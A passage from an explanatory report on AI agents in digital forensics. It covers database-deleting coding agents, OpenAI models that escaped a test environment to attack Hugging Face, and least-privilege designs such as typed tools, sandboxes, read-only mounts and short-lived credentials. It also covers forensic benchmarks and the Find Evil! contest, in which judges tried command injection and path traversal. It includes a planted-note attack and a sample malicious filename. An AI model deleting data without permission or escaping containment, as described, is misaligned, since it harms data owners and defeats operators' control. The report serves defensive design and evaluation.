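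The headline of the Live Science article comes from the agent's reply when Crane asked what had happened. The agent said that it had guessed, had acted without permission and had not understood the command before running it. This reply is better read as text that the model produced after the event, in answer to a question and with Crane's dismay evident in the conversation, than as the confession many reports call it. It may be accurate, but an investigator would rely on the record of the API call, the token's rights and Railway's deletion rules. An examiner who asks a forensic agent why it changed an image should give the answer the same limited weight.

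A third company lost its database during a clean-up. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes how an agent in Claude Code, which Protocol SIFT also uses, deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. The agent was trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. It evidently had permission to delete live infrastructure, and the owner, Grigorev, had not yet switched on the deletion protection that could have blocked it. He paid for faster support, and Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. He then added more backups, daily restore tests, and deletion protection. None of these measures changed the agent, which suggests that he expected it to make mistakes again.

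In all three cases, the agent acted outside its task because it had more access than the task required. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face went much further, since they attacked another company's systems.

### The missing denominator

These reports show that agents with real credentials have deleted live data without being asked to, but not how often this happens. Ten known deletions would be a rate of one in a hundred if there were a thousand sessions, or one in a million if there were ten million. Nobody outside the companies that run the agents can count the sessions, and incident catalogues leave out those in which nothing went wrong.

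The number of reports doesn't show how many incidents there were either, since a dozen articles about PocketOS would all describe the same one. The AI Incident Database's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) copies an article from Tom's Hardware, which retells Crane's post. Much of the other coverage also starts from that post, so most of the details come from Crane, who had lost his database and was angry with two suppliers. Railway's statement is valuable because it comes from a different source, although Railway also had a reputation to protect.

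Dramatic accidents also get more publicity. Losing a production database stops a business within minutes, and its customers notice, but a workstation still runs normally after an agent overwrites one of two timelines. An altered image may go unnoticed until someone hashes it again, and nobody may ever discover that a DNS query warned an intruder. The press therefore probably misses a larger share of the accidents that matter in forensic work than of those that matter in software operations.

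### From databases to evidence

A forensic laboratory is better prepared for deletion than PocketOS was. A live database is the only up-to-date original, but if an agent deletes a working copy, the examiner loses only the time it takes to make another from the master image. The laboratory loses this protection if the agent's account can also change the master, for example because it is stored on the same workstation or on a network drive the agent can write to. Railway's customers had backups, but they were exposed in the same way because a single command could delete them.

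Investigators sometimes cannot recreate a disk image because the original drive has been used since. A company may have put the laptop back into use after imaging it, or the image may come from a server that never stopped running.

Evidence images are full of credentials. A laptop may hold saved passwords, browser sessions and keys for cloud storage. An agent asked to find out where the customer list went might find such a key and use it to look in the employee's online account. The agent could do this as a routine step in the search, but it would give the examiner access to data that the investigation may have had no authority to open, and the employee might receive an automatic warning about a new login. None of the incident reports describes this, but the PocketOS agent did something similar when it used a token that gave it access well beyond its task.

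### Two anecdotes from forensic work

Yin and colleagues mention two failures in forensic work. In what they call a European law enforcement case study, a model summarised the contents of a mobile device, but nobody systematically logged its intermediate outputs. This broke the chain of custody, and the findings were later challenged on procedural grounds during judicial review. In the second, two independent forensic teams reached different conclusions because they had used different prompts, evidence filters and model settings.

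Yin and colleagues give no source for either account. The first names no police force, country, court or year, and doesn't say whether the challenge succeeded. The second was a simulated case in which the teams differed in three respects at once, so it can't show which difference mattered. Yin and colleagues also report, again without a citation, a civil case in which a model's results were excluded because the lawyers couldn't explain why it had flagged certain emails as suspicious. A laboratory could use all three as warnings when it plans its procedures, but it couldn't cite them as documented incidents.

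The police anecdote is still plausible. In Yin and colleagues' account, the failure was that there was no record of how the model got from a device's data to its summary. Unlike in the database cases, the model reportedly deleted and changed nothing, so read-only access would not have prevented the failure.

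## Design analyses of what an agent should be able to touch

The designer of a forensic agent must decide separately how much of the evidence the model interprets itself and what the agent can change or reach. A tool may do all its interpretation in tested code and still run as root, or it may pass raw data to the model but be unable to alter any data.

### How much the model interprets

Hilgert and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, argue that the more interpretation a tool does in tested code, the less the model can misread. They call the extent of the model's own reasoning its inference freedom level. A tool's inference constraint level is how far its design restricts that freedom, and the prompt specificity level is how far the examiner's request restricts it. "Run these three functions in this order" is highly specific, while "find out what happened" leaves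 the choice of steps to the model. The paper describes constraint and freedom as inversely proportional, but it defines no unit for either, so this can only mean that one falls as the other rises.

Their main example is the group membership of a Windows account. Suppose the examiner wants to know whether the departing employee had administrator rights on his laptop. Windows stores local accounts and groups in a part of the registry called the SAM. A tool with a low constraint level converts the registry to text and passes it to the model, which then has to do the following:

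1. Find the employee's account and its number, for example 1001.
2. Find the Administrators group, which Windows numbers 544 and stores under the hexadecimal key 00000220.
3. Decode the group's binary list of members, in which 1001 appears as the bytes E9 03 00 00 because Windows stores the lowest byte first.
4. Check whether the account's full identifier is in the list.

If the model slips at any step, its wrong answer can look as certain as a right one. At the other end of the scale, a function takes the account's name and returns its groups. A programmer codes the four steps once and can test them on registries from machines whose groups are already known. The model only has to call the function and report the result. A bug would repeat the same error in every case, but a tester can reproduce and fix it, whereas a model's slip may not recur when someone reruns the analysis.

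The function checks only what its programmer anticipated. On a company laptop, the local Administrators group often lists a group from the company's network instead of that group's individual members. The employee could have had administrator rights through the network group, and the function would still correctly report that the local list doesn't name him. A model reading the whole list might identify the network group and investigate it.

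Hilgert and colleagues also illustrate the levels in between with a request to list the deleted files in an image. The Sleuth Kit does this with `fls`, which marks deleted entries with an asterisk.

| Tool the server offers | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| `run_tsk_command()` | Choose the right Sleuth Kit program, write its options and interpret the output |
| `get_fls_output()` | Know that `fls` is the right program and interpret the output |
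| `get_file_system_hierarchy_using_fls()` | Recognise the asterisks |
| `list_deleted_files_using_fls()` | Choose this tool |

The last function name includes the method because a function called `extract_deleted_files()` might search the file system's index, the recycle bin or the raw disk, and each search finds different files. A model that got an empty result from one search could report that the employee had deleted nothing.

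On this scale, Lee's Protocol SIFT is less constrained than his phrase "high constraint" suggests. Deterministic tools produce its evidence, but the model writes its own commands and reads their raw output, which puts it near the top of the table.

A high level of constraint takes more programming and forensic expertise and makes the agent less flexible. If the server combines results from several tools by fixed rules, the model can't adapt the combination to an unusual case, but a model that combines the results itself may do so inconsistently. Hilgert and colleagues want a very high level of constraint for analysing artefacts but accept almost any method for guessing passwords, because an examiner can inspect the guesses afterwards. Giving the agent freedom does little harm when a mechanical check can catch every error, but few forensic conclusions can be checked that way.

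The analysis is theoretical. It doesn't measure how many errors each level prevents, and it leaves open whether a model reliably uses the information a server gives it. A server whose own code calls another language model can also undermine the argument.

### Guardrails in prompts and in code

A prompt-based guardrail is a written instruction to the agent, such as a file with a rule against writing to the evidence. Code or the operating system enforces an architectural guardrail regardless of the model's output, as when a device blocks all writes. The Find Evil! contest announcement required entrants to distinguish the two in their diagrams. Entrants who relied on prompts also had to document what happens when the model doesn't follow them.

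The same choice arises with tools. A general command line, which the announcement calls `execute_shell_cmd`, accepts any command the model writes, while a typed tool such as `get_amcache()` only reads a Windows record of programs on the machine. The server can also parse long output before the model sees it, which reduces the skimming that Vobbili blamed for invented indicators.

According to the announcement, an agent with only typed tools "physically cannot run destructive commands" because the server has none. That holds under three conditions:

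- **The agent has no other route.** Claude Code has a command line of its own, so adding a typed server restricts nothing until someone switches that command line off.
- **The typed tool handles its parameters safely.** If the server pastes a file name into a shell command, a file in the evidence named `x; rm -r ~` could make the workstation delete the user's home folder. The server should pass the name to the program as data, without a shell.
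- **The tool's code does nothing harmful.** Hilgert and colleagues warn that general-purpose database servers often include write functions, and that a server could work correctly while secretly sending case data to the internet. They call for audits and a curated repository of reviewed servers.

Typed tools don't limit the privileges of the server behind them, so if that server runs as root, a flaw in one narrow function can expose the whole machine.

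Loose parameter checking can also spoil an analysis without damaging anything. In some runs by Breitinger and colleagues, the model invented wrong parameters for a tool call. Instead of reporting an error, the server returned all the data unfiltered, which buried the relevant results. A typed tool should reject a parameter it doesn't recognise.

The announcement calls a custom server with typed tools the soundest of its suggested designs and also the most work. The SIFT Workstation has more than 200 tools, many with dozens of options, and someone has to decide which to wrap.

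### Code that the model writes in a sandbox

Typed tools are little help with a format they weren't built to read. Suppose the laptop contains a chat program whose database no forensic tool supports. An agent with only typed tools can report that it couldn't read the database. An agent with a general command line can write a script to parse it, but the script runs with all the rights of the agent's account.

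A third option is to let the model write code and run it in a sandbox, an environment that limits the files, programs and network addresses the code can reach. The code might be allowed to read the chat database and write to one output folder, with no network access. This allows nearly the same depth of analysis as the command line, with much less risk to the workstation.

The inference constraint level remains low because the model decides how to interpret the database. But the script records that interpretation in a form that people can read and rerun, whereas a model that interprets raw bytes leaves only its answer. If the script treats local times as UTC, the timestamp of every message sent from a British laptop in May will be an hour off, and a reviewer can find the line responsible. The examiner can also test the script on a chat account with messages sent at known times. Once the script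 passes, it can become a typed tool for later cases.

Running new code in the sandbox requires more review. A long run may leave dozens of untested scripts, and an examiner who doesn't read code can check only their output. A laboratory could use typed tools for routine artefacts and the sandbox for everything else, and require the report to identify findings that depend on new code.

### A deployment in layers

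No single limit covers all the accidental harms an agent can cause, so a laboratory has to combine several. For the laptop case, the layers could look like this:

| Layer | Harm prevented | Harm left open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only evidence at device level | Changes to the image, including journal replay | Misreading the evidence |
| Small root helper, with the agent unprivileged | Reconfiguring the workstation or making the image writable | Flaws in the helper or the kernel |
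| Output folder without overwrite | Loss of earlier results | False statements in new files |
| Container | Access to other cases and stored passwords | Access to everything placed inside, or escape through a flaw |
| Blocked network and a local model | Alerting the suspect, and disclosure to a provider | More mistakes, if the local model is weaker |
| Short-lived credentials for one case | Use of a key in other cases or after the job | Misuse within the case while the key is valid |
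| Filter for the warrant's scope | Reading data the warrant doesn't cover | Wrongly excluding relevant data |

**Read-only evidence.** A read-only loop device stops writes that go through the device, but a program with write permission can still open the image file directly and change it. The agent's account should therefore have only read permission. Breitinger and colleagues recommend the stronger measure of mounting the storage that holds the images read-only.

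Mounting a disk image usually requires root, but the agent doesn't need root itself. In privilege separation, a small helper program has the elevated rights, and a larger, less predictable program requests specific actions from it. For example, the agent could request partition 2 of the image "laptop-copy". The helper would check that name against the case's list of images, attach the image as a read-only device, mount the partition with fixed options and return the folder's path. The agent couldn't mount a file outside that list or change the options.

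The mount options should restrict more than writing. `nosuid` makes Linux ignore file settings that would let a program from the image run as root, and `nodev` makes it ignore device files that could open the workstation's own hardware. `noexec` blocks direct execution of programs in the image, but an agent can still run a script from the image through an interpreter. Project Navi, a company responding to a NIST consultation, proposes a similar division for software development agents, with an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner in separate containers.

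The helper must also not become a "confused deputy". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, uses this term for a trusted program that someone with fewer rights manipulates into acting for them. A helper that mounted any path on request would be a confused deputy. The separation also fails if the agent can gain root access another way, such as by using the SIFT Workstation's published default password.

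Mounting an image is still risky because the kernel parses a file system that the suspect controlled, and a malformed one might exploit a flaw in the kernel. The Sleuth Kit avoids this risk by reading the image from an ordinary account, so the agent should request a mount only when it needs one.

Ordinary Linux permissions can't make an output folder accept new files while protecting old ones, because an account that can create files in a folder can generally delete its own files there too. A write tool running under a different account from the agent's can protect the old files by refusing any filename that already exists. Breitinger and colleagues suggest confining such a tool to a case subfolder and limiting the size or rate of its writes, which helps prevent the disk from filling up.

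Tools in a container can access only the folders that the laboratory places there, but they share the workstation's kernel. A virtual machine gives stronger separation because it has its own kernel. Neither is certain to contain a capable model. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes how the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face left their test environment by exploiting, among other things, a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. The incident shows that some models can escape, but it is weak evidence of how often an agent on a routine examination would try, because OpenAI had given the models a hacking task and switched off the usual safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also warns of escape and advises separating the agent's execution from the infrastructure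 and from the service that runs the model.

Blocking network access prevents lookups that might alert a suspect and stops a malicious server from sending data out. If a tool needs a licence server, a firewall rule can permit that one address. If the model is hosted, the harness has to reach its provider. The laboratory can keep the tools offline and let only the harness connect, but the harness will still send the provider whatever the tools return.

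Hilgert and colleagues suggest that the server replace identifiers before the data reaches the model. The server might turn each email address into a label such as "person-07" and translate the label back when the model requests a search. This lets an agent follow a person through the evidence without receiving the address. This method needs a separate design for each type of case, and the surrounding messages may still reveal who the person is.

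A local model avoids the disclosure but may be easier to mislead. In Breitinger and colleagues' tests, planted notes misled larger models less often. They tested only models that run locally, so their results don't show whether commercial hosted models are harder to mislead.

**Credentials.** An agent may need keys for evidence storage, a case database or a model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job ends. They also recommend checking permissions at every request, because a decision made at start-up may be out of date by the time the agent relies on it. A key tied to one case would have limited an error like the one at PocketOS, where the agent found a token that worked far beyond its task. Such a key would not stop an agent from using passwords found in the evidence, which work wherever the suspect used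 them. Blocking the agent's network access protects against that.

Suppose a warrant covers only a suspect's messages from May. Telling the agent to ignore other months is a prompt-based guardrail. An architectural guardrail would use a conventional program to extract the May messages and give the agent only those. The agent must have no access to the full image, since it could bypass the filter by mounting the image or running a Sleuth Kit command. MCP's "roots" can list the permitted folders, but file permissions should match the list in case a server ignores it.

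Filtering works best on data with reliable dates and owners. A fragment of a deleted message in slack space may have neither, and a wrong device clock can date a May message to April. Someone has to decide in advance whether the filter passes such items to the agent or withholds them. If it withholds them, the report should say so, because the agent's failure to find a message is then weaker evidence that the message doesn't exist.

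### Rights on live endpoints

On a live endpoint, the evidence can't be read-only as a whole, so limits have to apply to individual actions. Hilgert and colleagues describe a server that lets a model list processes, network connections and logged-in users. It could also let the model end sessions, close connections and kill processes, or give it a full root shell. They point out that a shell increases the risk from a malformed command.

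Collecting evidence, isolating an endpoint and deleting malware carry different risks. Capturing an endpoint's memory changes a little of its data but leaves it working. Isolating the endpoint from the network is reversible, but it can interrupt a business and reveal the investigation to the intruder. Deleting malware may destroy the only copy of the evidence.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate roles for agents, including a "Reader" and an "Actuator". In an investigation, the Reader's account would be able to run only approved collection queries. Examiners could profile those queries in advance, which would largely address the concern behind Williams's advice to use a few trusted tools with a known footprint. The Actuator could isolate a machine, using a credential that the laboratory issues for that machine and that expires within minutes. Neither would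 need permission to delete anything, since a person could remove the malware after the Reader had copied it.

Giving an agent a separate account doesn't determine who may instruct it. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent has broad write access, so it deletes logs that the insider was not authorized to delete. An endpoint server should therefore check the permissions of the person making the request as well as the agent's.

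Human approval protects against hasty action but takes time. The agencies want approval for system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. The contest announcement stresses speed, citing an intruder who needed seven minutes from first access to start moving through a network. Against such an intruder, approval to isolate a machine comes too late if the responder on duty takes ten minutes to answer. A company could compromise by following the agencies' advice to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It could let the agent isolate an employee's laptop immediately, since someone can reconnect it, and require approval for a server on which customers depend. Deletion can usually wait for approval, particularly once the machine is offline.

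### Guidance from NIST and the national cyber agencies

Official advice on agent privileges is recent and written for organisations in general. In joint guidance published in May 2026, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. In a laboratory, the agent's commands could then be distinguished from the examiner's in a log, which is impossible if both use one account. The agencies also recommend that agents be unable to write to logs or change their own privileges.

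The same guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Seized phones and company mailboxes are almost always sensitive, so a strict reading would exclude agents from most real cases. The Australian Signals Directorate is more encouraging in its July statement. It sees potential for agents to become a "force multiplier" for cyber defenders and advises starting with lower-risk uses before expanding their autonomy and privileges. Test images and closed cases with known findings would fit that advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC considers an agent not ready for deployment if its users can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. This condition is harder to meet because, although a laboratory can demonstrate containment and monitoring, it would find it much harder to understand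 why a model chose a command.

NIST is still working out its position. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege, the minimum access a task needs, when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. They also ask how to link an agent's identity to the human who authorises it, and how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined from several sources. The last question matters in forensics because a phone's location records and a clinic's address may be harmless separately but reveal a medical visit when combined.

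Nobody knows which command an agent will run next, but a forensic laboratory can still partly apply least privilege. It knows which images belong to the case, what the warrant covers and where results should go, and it can set the agent's rights from those facts. This is harder on a live network, because investigators often don't know at the start which machines an intruder has reached.

Booth and colleagues list agents that analyse security information as a possible use case and consider them higher risk because the data are sensitive. Their paper is a consultation draft and contains no requirements. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, reports that a summary of the comments is out and that the scope of any project is still undecided.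 (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper had "AI".) NIST also proposes versions of its security control catalogue for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

### False conclusions from read-only access

The agent could reach a false conclusion even if every layer in the laptop deployment worked perfectly. Breitinger and colleagues demonstrated this kind of error with a server that offered 18 read-only tools for Autopsy, an open-source forensic program. Their disk image held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a text note falsely claiming that the animals were triceratopses. When the examiner asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos, the model said no and cited the note. It hadn't altered any data or contacted anyone. They reported a single run with a small local model, which shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

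A higher inference constraint level would only partly help. A function can return the note's text exactly, and the model can still treat its contents as true. Correct results can also lead to a wrong inference. One function might show that the employee's account had administrator rights, and another that the customer list arrived on 9 May. If the model concludes that the employee copied the list, that conclusion assumes he was using the laptop, which neither result shows.

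In the rhinoceros case, the narrow tools contributed to the error. The server returned every file as text, so a model that could process images never received the photographs. When Breitinger and colleagues added a tool that supplied them, the same model reported that the photographs contradicted the note. The change worked for one of the two models they tried. A laboratory that applies least privilege to read access as strictly as to write access may therefore withhold evidence that would correct the agent, even when the warrant covers that evidence.

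## Tests of forensic agents on known cases

In a test on a known case, someone establishes the answer before the agent starts, usually by staging the events. Testers call this answer the ground truth. By comparing the agent's findings with it, they can count the traces it found, missed or reported wrongly. Many tests combine recall and precision into an F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

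The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that flagged every file on a disk would have perfect recall, but its F1 score would be close to 0 because nearly all of its flags would be wrong.

### Search scripts written by language models

NIST's Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme publishes disk images with known contents for testing conventional forensic tools. *AutoDFBench* (Wickramasekara, Densmore and colleagues, 2025) used the programme's string search images to test scripts written by language models. A string search looks for a word or pattern anywhere on a disk, including in deleted files. In NIST's images, each line that a tool should find has its own four-digit number, so a program can score the results.

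The researchers chose GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3, StarCoder2-Instruct and WaveCoder, which had all done well on general coding tests. They gave each model 121 search tasks in two programming languages and with two sets of instructions. One set had 105 words, and the other had 418 and suggested libraries and commands. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 4,840 runs per model and 24,200 overall.

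GPT-4o had the highest average F1 score, 0.043, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 0.036, both with the longer instructions. The paper's results section swaps the two scores, but its table and conclusion agree on this order. GPT-4o produced a perfect result in 11 of its 4,840 runs, and Llama 3 produced none. Both leading models had solved at least 90% of HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, so general coding ability was a poor guide to forensic reliability.

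Counting only the best of ten attempts at each task raised the scores to 0.411 for GPT-4o and 0.427 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But identifying the best attempt requires the ground truth, which an examiner working on an open case doesn't have, so the average score matters more.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The two leading models date from 2024 and had to write each script in one attempt, without seeing any error messages. An agent can run its script, read the error and try again. It also rarely needs to write a string search, because tested tools for that already exist.

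*DFIR-Metric* (Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 14 models with a three-part test. In one part, which uses the same NIST material, the model writes a Python script to search a disk image, and human experts have validated the expected results. The other parts are 700 multiple-choice questions on forensic knowledge and 150 puzzles, such as recovering a hidden code from scrambled data. Models received each puzzle in three variants, which helps to separate a lucky answer from a reliable method.

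One of their scores gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a skipped question and −2 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns it p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. To score well, a model should therefore skip questions it is unsure about. This suits forensics, where admitting ignorance usually does less harm than a false finding.

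Cherif and colleagues also introduced a Task Understanding Score for tasks on which models get almost nothing right. It measures the share of required steps a model completes. The score can rank weak models, but it counts partial work that an examiner couldn't use, such as a script that opens the correct image but fails to find the string.

### What benchmarks count as correct

In late 2025, *AutoDFBench 1.0* (Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues, 2025) extended the framework to deleted files, file carving (rebuilding files from their contents without the disk's index), the Windows registry and SQLite databases. The new version has 63 test cases and 10,968 scenarios. It can score both agents and conventional tools, but the paper's experiments check the framework itself.

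NIST supplies registry files for testing but no list of their contents, so the researchers extracted the contents with a software library, regipy, and used its output as the ground truth for those files. A second library scored about 0.95 on several damaged or manipulated files but 0.0036 on one manipulated file. The score measures only how well the two libraries agree, so either could have misread that file.

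For file carving, the framework counts an image as recovered if the file opens and at least 20% of its bytes match the original. A tool could therefore get a perfect score with incomplete pictures. These may be enough to recognise a face, but an examiner who needs the exact file for a hash comparison would want a stricter test.

Researchers are developing similar tests for other forensic work. Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025) propose a method for testing timeline analysis, based on NIST's method. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tests how deeply incident response agents investigate, and *SecLog-Bench* (2026) tests reasoning about security logs.

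### Four designs for reconstructing an attack

In *CyberSleuth*, a study at the Politecnico di Torino, Fumero, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether complete agents could reconstruct attacks on web services. In each case, the team or an earlier benchmark project had set up a service, attacked it through a known vulnerability and recorded the network traffic. The agent received only this recording and had to name the service, identify the vulnerability by its CVE number (its entry in a public catalogue), judge whether the attack had succeeded and write a report.

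The researchers compared four designs on 20 incidents with vulnerabilities from 2024 or earlier. Fumero, in *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of LLM-based Agents for Forensic Analysis*, a master's thesis from the same project, describes them in more detail:

- **The baseline** came from the earlier benchmark and kept all its notes in the prompt, where they could exceed the amount of text the model can process.
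- **The single agent** also read individual packets, but it stored its findings in a database and had a better web search tool.
- **The traffic expert** used two agents. The main agent gave instructions in plain language, and a second agent turned them into commands for tshark, a program that analyses network traffic.
- **The flow reporter** had a second agent summarise each network conversation in a fixed format. The main agent then worked from the summaries and web searches and couldn't return to the traffic.

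All four used GPT-4o, and the researchers averaged the results over three runs per incident.

| Design | Correct service | Correct vulnerability | Correct on whether the attack succeeded | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42% | 14% | 13% | not given |
| Single agent | 45% | 28% | 47% | −0.11 |
| Traffic expert | 58% | 35% | 48% | 0.00 |
| Flow reporter | 67% | 45% | 62% | 0.45 |

The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient for the agents' judgements of whether each attack succeeded. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing and −1 for predictions that are always wrong. It is useful here because 14 of the 20 attacks succeeded, so an agent that always answered "yes" would have been right 70% of the time, more often than any of these designs.

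The single agent's correlation was negative because it tended to report that the attack had failed when it ran out of evidence. That would be a serious mistake in a forensic report, where an examiner should say that the evidence didn't settle the question.

### Freedom and reliability in the four designs

Hilgert and colleagues argue that an agent makes fewer mistakes when its tools leave it less to interpret, but they don't measure the effect. The comparison in Turin gives some support to the related idea of fixing the order of an agent's work. The flow reporter, which followed a fixed procedure, did better on every measure of accuracy than the traffic expert, which could run any tshark command. The comparison doesn't test whether conventional code should do the interpretation, because the flow reporter's summaries also came from a language model.

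Two runs of the traffic expert on the same attack show how its freedom could help or mislead it. In the successful run, the second agent noticed that the server identified itself as Apache 2.4.49. The main agent searched the web for that version and found the right vulnerability. In the other run, the second agent found the same kind of suspicious requests but didn't identify the server. The main agent searched for "web service directory traversal vulnerability", got results for several unrelated products and chose one for a Cisco firewall. Its report gave real evidence of a break-in and correctly concluded that the attack had succeeded, but named the wrong product.

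The flow reporter's fixed procedure had a drawback. In two incidents, the attacker used telnet, an old remote connection program, and left only faint traces in the traffic. The main agent concentrated on the contents of the conversations and missed the telnet connection.

The second agent couldn't read all of a long recording, so Fumero and colleagues gave each conversation a share of the reading budget in proportion to the square root of its length. With a budget of 30,000 tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, conversations of 10,000 and 1,000,000 tokens would receive about 2,700 and 27,300 tokens, because their square roots are 100 and 1,000. Dividing the budget in proportion to length would leave the shorter conversation with only about 300.

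The agent reads half of each share from the beginning of the conversation and half from the end. In this example it would miss about 97% of the longer conversation, and Fumero acknowledges that the decisive evidence could be in the middle. Such an agent should report which parts it didn't read, or an examiner could assume that the search was complete.

### Six models and their web searches

The researchers then tested the flow reporter with six models on the same 20 incidents.

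| Model | Correct service | Correct vulnerability | Correct on whether the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 45% | 62% |
| o3 | 75% | 48% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 68% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85% | 67% | 78% |
| Kimi K2 | 82% | 63% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 53% | 60% |

Newer models have since replaced all six, so the comparison between them is more useful than their absolute scores. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, which anyone can download, did about as well as GPT-5, so a laboratory that runs a model locally for confidentiality may not see many more mistakes. However, the researchers used these two models through a cloud service, and both need far more powerful hardware than a small local model such as ForensicLLM.

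Much of the accuracy depended on web searches. GPT-4o searched in 95% of runs, but its results included the correct CVE number in only 54%. Llama 4 searched every time and found the right number in 80% of runs, but chose a different one in about 30% of those cases. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 chose the right number 90–95% of the time when it was in their results. o3 searched in only half its runs and relied more on what it had learned in training, which the researchers describe as overconfidence.

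An agent without network access couldn't make these searches, so a laboratory that blocks the network shouldn't expect the same scores. The laboratory could give the agent a local copy of the vulnerability catalogue, but the researchers didn't test this.

### New incidents and clean traffic

Old vulnerabilities are a weak test because a model's training data may describe them. Fumero and colleagues therefore staged ten more incidents, using five services and vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025. With GPT-5, the flow reporter identified the vulnerability in eight of the ten incidents and correctly judged whether the attack succeeded in nine. The paper's headline accuracy of 80% is based on these ten incidents. Its 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 94%, and incidents that share a service provide less information than ten unrelated ones would.

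The researchers also gave the agent ten recordings of ordinary web browsing. It reported no attacks but flagged two possible attempts to guess a password, which was reasonable because the researchers had deliberately entered several wrong passwords each time. With only ten recordings and no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in four, and brief browsing sessions are much simpler than a busy company's traffic.

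The attack recordings were also simpler than real evidence. They contained only unencrypted traffic between the attacker and the service, whereas an investigator usually has to find the relevant traffic first. In another test, the agent analysed ten recordings of malware infections mixed with background traffic and correctly identified the infected machine and its user in nine. These recordings are public exercises, and the model could have seen their published solutions in training or found them through its web search.

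Finally, 25 volunteers rated reports on four of the new incidents. The average scores were 4.33 out of 5 for completeness, 4.23 for usefulness and 4.31 for logical coherence. The paper calls the volunteers experts, but 12 of them rated their own forensic expertise as low. All 25 saw only reports on investigations that the agent had completed successfully. The ratings therefore show that people liked correct reports, but not whether they would have noticed a well-written report that named the wrong product.

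### The Find Evil! contest

SANS ran a much larger test, the Find Evil! contest, between 15 April and 15 June 2026. SANS asked teams of up to five people to turn Protocol SIFT into a fully autonomous incident response agent. SANS Institute (2026) admitted in its launch announcement that Protocol SIFT "hallucinates more than the team would like".

According to the contest announcement, each entry needed eight components:

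1. open-source code
2. a video of the agent at work, with at least one self-correction
3. an architecture diagram that separated guardrails in code from those in prompts
4. a written description of the project
5. documentation of the test data
6. a report on accuracy, including false positives, missed artefacts and invented claims
7. instructions for running the agent
8. logs that let judges trace any finding to the tool call that produced it

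The organisers received 291 submissions, and only 123 qualified for judging. SANS calls these 123 entries "finalists", but the cut came from the submission requirements, so the word doesn't mean that judges had already selected them for quality. Ninety practising incident responders then carried out 1,775 evaluations, or about 14 per finalist. SANS Institute describes three rounds of judging:

1. **Running the agents.** Judges ran the entries on real case data and scored what the agents did. Documentation alone earned no points.
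2. **Attacking the safeguards.** Judges tried to make the agents alter the systems under investigation. They attempted direct tampering, path traversal (file paths that lead out of the permitted folder) and command injection (extra commands hidden in a tool's input).
3. **Checking the results again.** Judges ran finalists on evidence their teams had never seen and traced the findings back to the raw artefacts. They disregarded claims they couldn't reproduce.

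The third round uses a case the teams have never seen, so they can't tune their agents to it as they can to the sample cases. This addresses a weakness of Lee's stage demonstration, in which he had chosen the attack himself. However, SANS's description of the rounds doesn't mention any uncompromised machines, so it doesn't show how often the agents would report an attack that hadn't happened.

The ranking also combines accuracy with autonomy, the handling of hallucinations, guardrails, the audit trail and documentation. SANS reports that teams that disclosed their failures generally outscored those that claimed perfection. This gave teams a reason to be honest, but a laboratory can't assume that the first-place agent finds more evidence than the fifth. SANS's accounts of the results don't include a score for the original Protocol SIFT on the same evidence, which would have shown how much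 the winners improved on it.

### How the five winners work

*SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (SANS Institute, 27 August 2026) announces five winners, all of them harnesses that use an existing language model. SANS describes a common pattern of read-only evidence, a fixed list of typed tools, no general command line and a hash-chained log. The winners differ mainly in how they check the model's conclusions.

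**Mulder** won first place. Its developer, Caleb Evans, is an AI engineer who had no security background. The harness has 145 typed tools and divides an investigation into five phases: planning, running tools, analysing the output, challenging the findings and reporting. In the fourth phase, the agent argues against its own conclusions before it writes them down. In one investigation of 11 systems with 120 gigabytes of evidence, Mulder logged 773 tool calls. At one minute per call, an examiner would need almost 13 hours to check them.

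**TRUDI**, built by the incident responder Trinity Harrison, came second. It sends the model's work through more than 15 gates, which are checks in the server's code that the model can't skip, and links its findings in chains of cause and effect. In one test, the opening briefing contained false indicators of an attack. TRUDI searched the evidence for them, found nothing at its 54th tool call and rejected the briefing. An agent that accepted the briefing would have started with the wrong theory of the case, as can happen in a real investigation when a client is mistaken about how an intruder got in.

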